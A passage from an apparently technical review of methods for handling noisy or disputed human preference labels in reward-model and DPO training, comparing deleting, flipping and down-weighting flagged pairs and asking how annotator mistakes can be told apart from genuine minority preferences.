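Later experiments used the same kind of detector to compare flipping with deletion. In PrefCleanBench, deleting the Anthropic-HH pairs with the lowest gaps gave an average reward of 6.33, and flipping them gave 5.25. In the earlier study by Yeh and colleagues, which cleaned only the lowest 10%, deletion gave 5.80 and flipping gave 5.41, compared with 5.30 without cleaning. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that flipping can beat keeping, but deletion beat flipping in both PrefCleanBench and the earlier study.

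#### Source-aware cleaning

Yeh and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses the treatment according to the likely cause of the problem. They call it source-aware cleaning, and it relies on the votes of eight reward models:

- If all eight oppose a label, flip it, because the cause is probably a human mistake.
- If five to seven oppose it and the pair comes from the harmlessness data, delete it, because both answers are probably bad.
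- Keep everything else, including the subjective cases.

The rule flips 7.1% of Anthropic-HH and deletes roughly another 8%. GPT-4o compared the resulting language model with one trained on the original data, using 100 test prompts. The model trained on the cleaned data won or tied on 77% of them, the highest rate of any method in the study. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way. The win-tie rates with three other training methods were 71% to 73%.

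The average rewards in the paper's appendix are less flattering to the rule.

| Pairs treated | Deleted | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All eight reward models oppose the label | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| At least five of the eight oppose it | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| One chosen reward model opposes it | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o rates the rejected answer higher | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Lowest 10% of reward gaps | 5.80 | 5.41 |

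Source-aware cleaning scored 7.32 on this measure. Flipping every label that most of the committee opposed, without separating mistakes from bad answers, scored 7.40. Deleting the same pairs scored 7.14. These differences are too small to rank the three approaches, so the study doesn't show that matching the treatment to the cause works better than treating all flagged pairs the same way.

Yeh and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. However, they measured each model on its own test set, and the second set appears to have gone through the same cleaning. Labels are easier to predict after a committee of reward models has made them more consistent, whether or not they are closer to what people want.

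In the table, flipping did better than deletion for both committee votes but worse for the other three detectors. On Anthropic-HH, PrefCleanBench also found flipping better for the unanimous vote, but it found deletion better by 0.28 points for the majority vote. One study used a committee of eight older reward models, and the other used six stronger ones.

#### Unsafe answers on LMArena

The most striking gain from flipping comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which studied votes from LMArena, a website where people ask two language models a question and choose the better answer. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. This gives the developer a list of what the voters in a dataset reward and punish.

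Refusing the user's request was the feature with the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points after the researchers controlled for length. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one model had typically refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

Movva and colleagues then flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of this feature and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25% on the safety questions. The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on safety, so it had learned to score unsafe answers above safe ones. The model trained with 1,000 flipped labels scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within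 the original model's margin of error.

The paper never reports a reward model trained with these pairs deleted. The researchers once removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the data, but only to check statistically whether voters' taste for sexual content merely reflected their dislike of refusals. They found that it did not.

Deletion might have achieved part of the gain. If the 1,000 pairs were the only ones training the reward model to favour unsafe answers, removing them should have brought its safety score back towards 25%, the level expected by chance, which would account for about 16 of the 37 points gained. To score well above chance, the model needs examples in which a refusal beats an unsafe answer. The original votes contained few of those, and flipping added them. This split is rough, because other pairs in the data may also raise or lower the score.

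Most of these flips reversed choices that the voters apparently meant, rather than correcting mistakes. Movva and colleagues replaced a common preference with a safety policy, then measured how well the reward model had learned that policy. They tested only the reward model and did not use it to train a language model.

### When flipping works

Flipping has done best when there was strong evidence that the other answer should win. On Anthropic-HH, flipping the labels that a whole committee opposed beat deleting them by 0.51 points in one study and 0.56 in the other, and flipping scored higher under all three reward models used as judges in PrefCleanBench. By the previous section's estimate, mislabels far outnumber correct labels among such pairs. For the LMArena pairs, the evidence came from the content of the answers. The developers had decided that a refusal should beat an unsafe answer,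 so they knew which answer each label should favor.

Most detectors provide weaker evidence that a label is wrong. A low reward gap or an unfavourable rating from GPT-4o can have several other causes, and deleting the example is an acceptable response to most of them, at least in a large dataset.

Even flipping by unanimous vote can hurt on other data. On HelpSteer2, it scored more than a point below no cleaning. Scarce data does not by itself make flipping the better choice either. HelpSteer2 is by far the smallest of the four datasets, so it has the most to lose from deletion, but deletion still beat flipping there with four of the five detectors.

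Whether enough other pairs address the same question, the condition from the previous section, seems to matter more. After the majority vote removed doubtful pairs from Anthropic-HH, tens of thousands of other pairs still showed what a helpful answer looks like. On LMArena, most of the votes on unsafe requests favored the same kind of answer, so deleting the worst of them would have left little to learn from.

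That explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would take only three reward models, two of which Movva and colleagues have already trained. All three use the LMArena votes, with the same 1,000 pairs kept for one model, deleted for another and flipped for the third.

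## Does giving flagged pairs less weight avoid the choice?

Deleting or flipping a flagged pair treats an uncertain label as settled. A developer can instead account for the uncertainty in the loss, without deciding what to do with each pair. But under some losses designed for this purpose, a label has almost no effect on training once the model confidently disagrees with it, so these losses in effect still delete pairs, gradually and without producing a list of them.

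### Turning doubt into a soft label

Suppose the developer knows that a recorded label is wrong with probability q. If the label is right, the loss on the true label is −log s(D). If it is wrong, the true label is the opposite one, and the loss is −log s(−D). The expected loss on the true label is therefore

−(1 − q) log s(D) − q log s(−D)

This is the loss for a soft label that gives a share q to the rejected answer. On average, this label trains the model the same way the unknown true label would.

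The other treatments are crude substitutes for the soft label. Compared with it, keeping the pair shifts the slope by q towards the recorded choice, and flipping the pair shifts it by 1 − q the other way. In the 50–20–30 mix from earlier, about 65% of the flagged labels are wrong if half of the no-answer pairs count as wrong. The slope is then off by 0.65 if the label is kept and by 0.35 if it is flipped, whatever D is.

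Deleting a flagged pair introduces no error if the model already gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − q, and the error grows as the model's prediction moves away from that value. Deletion is therefore a good substitute only when training on other pairs has already brought the model close to that probability.

All this requires knowing the probability that a particular label is wrong, given which answer won, and developers rarely know it. They may have a rough error rate for the whole dataset, but using that rate as q can make matters worse.

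### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of using an overall error rate e, the chance that a true label was recorded the wrong way round. The simpler one, label smoothing or conservative DPO, gives every pair a soft label with q = e. Their own method, robust DPO, uses

loss = [(1 − e) × (−log s(D)) − e × (−log s(−D))] / (1 − 2e)

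The corrected loss subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, whereas label smoothing adds it. Averaged over correct and reversed recordings of the same true label, the terms for the opposite label cancel. This leaves the ordinary loss on the true label multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², or 1 − 2e, where e is the probability that a label is reversed. Dividing by 1 − 2e restores the ordinary loss.

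For example, suppose 90% of accurate labels for one kind of question would favour the direct answer, and annotators record 20% of all labels the wrong way round. The direct answer then wins 74% of the recorded labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

| Labels and loss | Probability learned for the direct answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels, ordinary loss | 90% | 2.20 |
| Recorded labels, ordinary loss | 74% | 1.05 |
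| Recorded labels, label smoothing with e = 0.2 | 64% | 0.59 |
| Recorded labels, robust DPO with e = 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |

The errors have already pulled the learned probability towards 50%, and label smoothing pulls it further. This is consistent with the argument for soft labels, because 20% is the wrong value of q for almost every pair. Only 2.7% of the labels that favour the direct answer are wrong, compared with 69% of the labels against it. Soft labels with those two values would recover the 90% exactly, but the developer would already need to know the 90% to calculate them.

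Robust DPO avoids this problem because its errors on individual pairs average out. It adds e / (1 − 2e) to the ordinary loss's push toward every recorded label, which is 0.33 at an error rate of 20%. As Chowdhury and colleagues note, it therefore pushes harder in the wrong direction on pairs whose labels are reversed. The method still works because correct labels are more common.

The correction also requires more data. By their analysis, at an error rate of e, robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO would need with clean labels. That is 2.8 times at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

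#### What happens if the guess is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume the error rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. In the example, if the guessed error rate is e, robust DPO learns a probability of (0.74 − e) / (1 − 2e).

| Guessed error rate | Probability learned | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
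| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | towards 100% | no finite value |

If the guessed error rate is too low, the loss corrects only part of the error. Guessing too high is more dangerous, because only 26% of the recorded labels oppose the direct answer. With a guess of 26% or more, the loss treats all of that opposition as mistakes and keeps pushing the gap up for as long as training continues.

The same thing happens on a topic where no labels are mistaken. If 15% of annotators prefer the other answer after careful thought and the developer assumes an error rate of 15%, the model learns that everyone agrees, even if no detector flags anything.

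#### How well the correction works

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99.

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the same losses with two larger base models on three datasets. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, robust DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. With 20% reversed, its win rate was higher in three. With the original labels, it was lower in all six.

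### Losses that fade out rejected labels

A developer can also put the error rate inside the logarithm. The loss is then minus the logarithm of (1 − e) s(D) + e s(−D), which is the probability of seeing the recorded label. In the example, this loss also reaches its minimum at the correct gap of 2.20, but it treats individual labels very differently from robust DPO. If the model assigns a label a very low probability, the label is probably one of the errors the formula allows for, so it has little effect on training.

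The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues already had this property, because the loss allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, equivalent to a 5% error rate. At a gap of −4, the gradient from a label has a magnitude of 0.24, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss.

Fujisawa and colleagues wanted a loss for which this pull provably vanishes, as it does for redescending estimators in classical statistics. They analysed how much a reversed label shifts the trained parameters as the model favours the opposite label ever more strongly. For ordinary DPO and four variants, the effect never falls to zero. It stays bounded for DPO, label smoothing, robust DPO and Dr. DPO (a distributionally robust version), but is unbounded for IPO, which uses a squared loss.

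Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the effect of a reversed label by an extra factor:

weight = s(g)^γ × s(−g)

Here g is the reward gap D, the model's own margin for the labelled answer, and γ is a constant set to 2. The second factor, s(−g), is the weight the label would have under ordinary DPO. At g = −4, s(g) is 0.018 and s(−g) is 0.982, so the weight is 0.018² × 0.982, or about 0.0003. The first factor makes the weight about 3,100 times smaller than under ordinary DPO.

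The table compares the push towards the recorded label under each loss, with e = 0.2 and γ = 2. A developer can rescale any row by changing the learning rate, so the change along a row matters more than the difference between rows.

| Loss | D = −4 | D = −2 | D = 0 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
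| Error rate inside the logarithm | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.092 |

The first three losses have their largest gradients on pairs where the model most strongly favors the response labeled worse. The last two have theirs where the model only slightly favors one response. The peak is at a gap of about −0.7 for the loss with the error rate inside the logarithm and about +0.7 for Hölder-DPO.

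#### What the theorem assumes

Fujisawa and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels are reversed, that the model can represent the true preferences exactly, and that reversed labels have almost no probability under the true model. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because it fails for pairs that annotators find close, though it suits clear-cut ones. If annotators would split 98 to 2 on a pair, a reversed label has a probability of 0.02, which the exponent of 2 shrinks to 0.0004. If they would split 60 to 40, it has a probability of 0.4, which shrinks only to 0.16.

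On close questions, Hölder-DPO at its default setting pushes the model towards certainty in the majority answer, although the push weakens as the model grows more confident, and training may end before it gets close. With γ = 2, Fujisawa and colleagues minimise −3s(D)² + 2s(D)³ for each pair. The values for a label and its opposite always add up to −1. If the labels on a question split 60 to 40, the minority therefore cancels an equal number of majority labels, and the remaining 20% push the gap D up without limit. The ordinary loss stops at a gap of 0.41, where the model gives the majority answer a probability of 60%.

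Liang and colleagues prove the same result for the main term of their own loss, which they call noise-tolerant. At its minimum, the model gives the majority answer a probability of 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. They see this as an advantage, because random errors below 50% can't change which answer has the majority. But they keep a small share of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

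#### What the experiments found

Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and used it to train language models of 8 and 12 billion parameters with Hölder-DPO and with ordinary DPO. GPT-4 preferred the Hölder-DPO models' answers 63.1% and 64.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for ordinary DPO.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of reversed labels, but the estimate depends on γ. In the film-review task with 40% of labels reversed, it was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. The estimate of about 25% for Anthropic-HH uses the default γ, so its agreement with other published figures is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems.

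Other methods delete pairs openly as part of training. Liang and colleagues fix the total weight in advance and let the optimiser choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. They prove that the best weights are 0 for the pairs with the highest losses and 1 for the rest, so the optimum is deletion even though the method allows partial weights. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport to match the model's predictions to a fixed share of the data, leaving out labels that contradict the consensus among similar examples.

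Liang and colleagues tested their fading loss on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels reversed. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 82.7%, compared with 86.3% for the fading loss and 88.1% when they also deleted high-loss pairs. Without these reversals, ordinary DPO scored 90.6%, the fading loss 89.2%, and the fading loss with deletion 89.4%.

### Estimating an error rate for each pair or annotator

Every method so far applies one formula to the whole dataset, but people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate error rate for each pair and put it inside the logarithm. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, predicts this rate by logistic regression from the lengths of the answers, how predictable they are under the language model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the regression and the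 language model.

As a pair's error rate rises, its treatment shifts smoothly from keeping it, to deleting it at 0.5, to flipping its label. The reliability estimates of Luo and colleagues work in a similar way. A flipped label has only a weak effect on the model when the model strongly disagrees with the flip.

Xu and colleagues planted errors in up to 40% of the labels and measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. These are their results for a model with a billion parameters:

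| Dataset and share of labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, none | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

The method recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but the test favoured it. To plant errors, Xu and colleagues used another logistic regression on the same kinds of features and reversed the labels to which it gave an error probability above 0.8. Real mistakes are unlikely to follow answer length so closely. On UltraFeedback without planted errors, accuracy rose by almost five points, but the win rate of the model's answers was no higher than with ordinary DPO.

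HH Golden is also an unusually easy dataset. Its preferred answers are GPT-4 rewrites, and ordinary DPO ranks nearly all the clean pairs correctly. Fujisawa and colleagues found nearly all the planted errors in the same dataset. Reversed labels have almost no probability there, as their theorem requires, so neither result shows how well the methods handle real disagreement.

The formula also can't separate errors from preferences without outside assumptions. In the earlier example, 74% of the recorded labels favoured the direct answer. A 90% preference with a 20% error rate would produce that share, but so would a 74% preference with no errors or a 10% preference with an 80% error rate. Xu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that all annotators share one underlying intention and that deviations from it come from distraction or tampering.

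#### Rating the annotators

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is. For each pair, it multiplies the model's odds for the chosen answer by the odds that the annotator is right. At a gap of −2, the model's odds are 0.135 to 1. If the annotator is right 90% of the time, their odds are 9 to 1, and the product is 1.2 to 1. The label then has a 55% chance of being correct, so the method trains on a soft label with q = 0.45. It then sets each annotator's reliability to the average of these probabilities over all their labels, and repeats.

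This comes close to the ideal soft label, because q now depends on the individual pair. The method generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general instructions, by up to seven percentage points across four training losses and two base models.

The net push from a label is the probability that the label is correct minus s(D). This difference is positive whenever the annotator's reliability is above one half, so the label still pushes training in its recorded direction. The push fades towards zero as the model's disagreement with the label grows, which means the method gradually deletes doubtful labels. Cao and colleagues write that a strongly doubted label reverses the direction of training, but this happens only for annotators estimated to be wrong more often than right.

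The reliability score can reduce the weight of a careful annotator's labels because their preferences are unusual. Suppose the model agrees with 60% of an annotator's labels, at a gap of 2, and disagrees with the other 40%, at a gap of −2. If the reliability starts at 0.9 and the model stays fixed, repeated updates lower it to 0.63. Each dissenting label then pushes the model about 8% as hard as it would under the ordinary loss, even if the annotator made no mistakes.

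### Learning the weights

A small set of trusted labels can replace some of these assumptions. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict two error rates for each answer: the chance that a good answer was marked bad, and the chance that a bad one was marked good. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels. It then measures how closely the estimates match trusted labels on similar answers, and adjusts the network to improve the match. Finally, it trains a reward model with a version of the robust DPO correction that allows the two rates to differ.

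Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of rated single answers. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and reversed some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model's predictions explain. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

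| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain came from letting the error rates vary between answers. The better reward models also produced safer language models. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, one model's safety score rose from 0.67 without correction to 0.79 with it.

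What counts as an error depends on the trusted labels. To illustrate why error rates vary, Pan and colleagues describe two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They say neither quality is better in general, but then suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so an annotator who prefers empathy adds noise. If the people who label the trusted set also prefer empathy, the method will learn to correct the annotators who prefer practical help.

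#### Doing without trusted labels

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on the sum and the difference of the two answers' implicit rewards. The method makes a trial update with the current weights, tests the updated language model, and changes the weighting network in the direction that would have improved the result.

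The test uses consistency as a substitute for trusted labels. Qu and colleagues translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. A model that confidently prefers one answer for the original prompt should prefer the same answer for the reworded prompt. Only the prompt changes, so a model that always favours the longer answer would pass.

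The method still did well when GPT-5.1 compared its answers with those from ordinary DPO. On a summarisation dataset, it won 61% to 62% of the comparisons with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels reversed. On Anthropic-HH, it won 65%, 74% and 41% at the same three noise levels. Many of the comparisons at the 40% level were ties, and the method still won more often than it lost. A version that used trusted labels for the test gave similar results. Qu and colleagues point out that a small trusted set may not represent the full range of preferences, even if its labels are correct.

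The learned weights separated deliberately reversed labels from the rest less clearly when more labels were reversed. On the summarisation data with 20% reversed, the average weight was 0.33 for reversed labels and 0.72 for the rest. On Anthropic-HH with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52.

### Deletion without a list

A fading loss can greatly weaken labels that consistently go against the majority pattern. In the earlier example with 9,600 everyday pairs and 400 emergency pairs, brief answers rightly won 300 of the emergency pairs. DPO starts with a gap of zero for every pair, so at first all the labels pull equally hard. But suppose the model first learns from the everyday pairs that detailed answers are better, and applies this to emergencies until the gap for the 300 labels is −4. Under Hölder-DPO, those 300 labels together now pull about as hard as one label on which the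 model is undecided, compared with almost 600 such labels under the ordinary loss.

If the model learns to distinguish emergencies from other cases early enough, the 300 labels can still determine how it handles them. The milder fading losses also leave these labels more influence. With an error rate of 0.2 inside the logarithm, they have as much influence as about 50 labels on which the model is undecided. The outcome depends on the loss and the order in which the model learns things, not on anyone's review of the emergency pairs.

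A developer who deletes flagged pairs at least has a file of what was removed and can count how many pairs came from each topic or annotator. Training with a fading loss leaves all the pairs in the dataset, so a description of the data would suggest that every label counted. Weighting can also increase the influence of the groups a model serves worst, but none of the methods above is designed to do that.

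Supporters of weighting can reply that the weights are easy to inspect. If the loss has a fixed formula, the developer can compute each pair's weight from the trained model's reward gap. Fujisawa and colleagues do something similar when they sort pairs by the probability the model gives to each label and list the lowest as suspected errors. When they read some of the pairs removed from Anthropic-HH, they found many requests that a model should refuse, where both answers gave the information. These are no-answer pairs, and deleting them is reasonable. If a developer found a group of sound labels among the suspected errors, they could restore those pairs to full weight and train again.

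The reply holds only if someone makes the list and checks it. A low weight shows that the model's prediction conflicts with the label, but this is partly because the loss gave the label so little influence. The weights also reveal little when they barely differ between wrong and correct labels, as on Anthropic-HH with 40% of the labels reversed.

Making the list doesn't have to lower performance. Fujisawa and colleagues cleaned the Anthropic-HH data this way, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data.

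## Can a mistake be told apart from a minority preference?

Counting labels can't show which dissenting labels are mistakes. Suppose 100 people label the same pair, and 70 choose answer A and 30 choose answer B. Perhaps all 100 prefer A, but each had a 30% chance of choosing B by mistake, for instance by misreading an answer. Or perhaps nobody made a mistake and 30 people prefer B, which Anscombe would have called inherent variability. The pooled labels are identical, so a detector that uses only those labels must treat both cases alike. If it flags the 30 B labels as mistakes, it will be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

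Asking the 30 people again would show whether they slipped or prefer B. Only about nine of them will choose B again if they slipped, but nearly all of them will if they prefer it. Asking just five of them would be enough, because the chance that five people who prefer A all slip again is about 0.2%.

Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Some people may think neither answer deserves to win and guess because the interface makes them choose. Slips and minority preferences can also occur together. The table adds an example of each.

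| What lies behind the labels | Labels for A and B | B voters who choose B again | People who would choose "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and 30% slip | 70 and 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 |
| 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B, with no slips | 70 and 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| 40 prefer A, and 60 have no preference and guess | 70 and 30 | 15 of 30 | 60 |
| 80 prefer A and 20 prefer B, and one in six slips | 70 and 30 | 16 of 30 | 0 |

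The last two rows look almost the same after a repeat, and only a "neither" option tells them apart.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal how far a group leans towards one answer, but not how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people had no preference. The proof covers any number of pairs, so collecting more of these choices doesn't help. Repeated labels from the same annotators reveal how much of the disagreement is stable, and a "neither" option reveals how many people had no preference.

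The stable part of the disagreement has a simple formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average choice. Then

τ / 2 = (how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer)

In all four rows of the table, two people disagree 42% of the time. When everyone prefers A but 30% of answers are slips, people also contradict themselves 42% of the time, so τ is 0. When 30 people firmly prefer B, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.84.

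Pooled labels also hide how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can't learn the average reward of differing users from anonymous preferences. Suppose 70 people favour A by one point and 30 favour B by four. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 52% of the labels go to A, yet the average reward is half a point higher for B. A group in which everyone slightly favours A would produce the same split.

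### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the repeat test on moral choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. They note that surveys of moral preferences typically ask each person only once.

A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Their answers varied most when the choice involved many trade-offs.

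These rates give a rough idea of how to read a 70 to 30 split. Suppose everyone has a preference and slips equally often. About 26 of the 30 labels for B would then come from people who prefer B if the slip rate were 6%, but only about 13 if it were 20%. Choosing between chatbot answers is a different task, so this range is only an illustration, but it shows that a plausible error rate can leave it unclear whether half the dissenting labels are mistakes or preferences.

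Showing annotators some items twice is fairly cheap. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and at least 20 other items between the two showings.

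A developer can learn more from that number about the dataset than about any one person. If an annotator contradicts themselves on 20% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Across 100 such annotators, it falls to about two points. A developer can't tell from either figure whether a particular flagged label is a slip, unless that pair was among the repeats.

A changed answer also isn't always a mistake. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session, and found that some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, even when they are collected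 over several sessions.

### Related choices and written reasons

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can look for stable preferences without asking anyone again. For example, the same 100 people might label two pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether an assistant should ask a question before it recommends something, and split 70 to 30 on each. If the minority labels were independent mistakes, about nine people would be in the minority both times, but a stable preference could put all 30 there.

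Written reasons can help show whether a single label is a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI*, using a language task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it.

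The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. This is close to the earlier definition of a mislabel. By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. The items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, so much of the disagreement remained.

One item shows why it matters who does the second check. Its first sentence says a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and its second puts the price at up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote among them would have kept a label that its own author had withdrawn.

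Automatic detectors did poorly at finding the withdrawn labels. Methods that track how a model learns each label during training did significantly worse than GPT-4, and GPT-4 did worse than people. But the human procedure took about 20 minutes of annotators' time per item, and a preference pair with two long answers would probably take longer. The annotators also read one another's explanations before they judged their own, so some may have given up a defensible view because the others disagreed.

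When there are no repeat labels or stated reasons to check, the kind of question is a weaker clue to whether a disagreement is a mistake. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is noise, but disagreement about whether a text is sexist reflects the annotators' own experience. They also warn against using detailed rules to force annotators to agree. In one study of television violence, such rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show.

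Widely used preference datasets rarely include the same person's second rating of the same answer, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Some public datasets do contain more than a pooled label:

| Dataset | What people judged | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Pairs of answers | Four people's separate choices, including ties and strength of preference |
| HelpSteer2 | Two answers to each prompt | Separate scores from three to five people |
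| PRISM | Single answers | Links between ratings by the same person, and some repeated items |
| PluriHarms | How harmful a prompt is | Links between ratings by the same person, annotators' traits, and similar prompts |
| VariErr NLI | How two sentences relate | Written reasons and a later check by the same people |

### Why annotators disagree

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how common disagreement is. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgements behind both datasets, which had been public only in aggregated form. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, and left out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly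 preferred it.

Some of these pairs had already had a form of cleaning. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, cutting the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could fall into more than one category. The table shows seven of the ten.

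| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. One cause of disagreement is errors in the model's answer, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others do. Most of the other causes resemble the subjective requests and differing criteria that Yeh and colleagues found in Anthropic-HH.

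The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the researchers worked out the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason for a split even when someone misread the question. The study shows that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs, but finding out how many actually did would require repeat annotations.

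Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and found that the gap between the two answers' reward scores was about as large when annotators split as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. So when a reward model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one, that doesn't indicate that people would agree the label is wrong.

Annotators may also split because they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not, giving a short reason. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. A method that keeps only the top answer would discard the other acceptable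 ones.

For example, one prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If those two had been forced to choose, they might have picked different answers without either of them making a mistake or objecting to the answer they didn't pick.

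The 79% is weaker evidence about consensus than the paper's title suggests. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that people saw merit in several answers. Chua and colleagues also chose prompts where people's backgrounds were likely to matter, and they don't claim that their sample is representative of Malaysia.

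### When there may be no preference to find

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption that slips and minority preferences share, namely that each annotator has a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later research found that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for it, and that the wording can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of response and propose a treatment for each:

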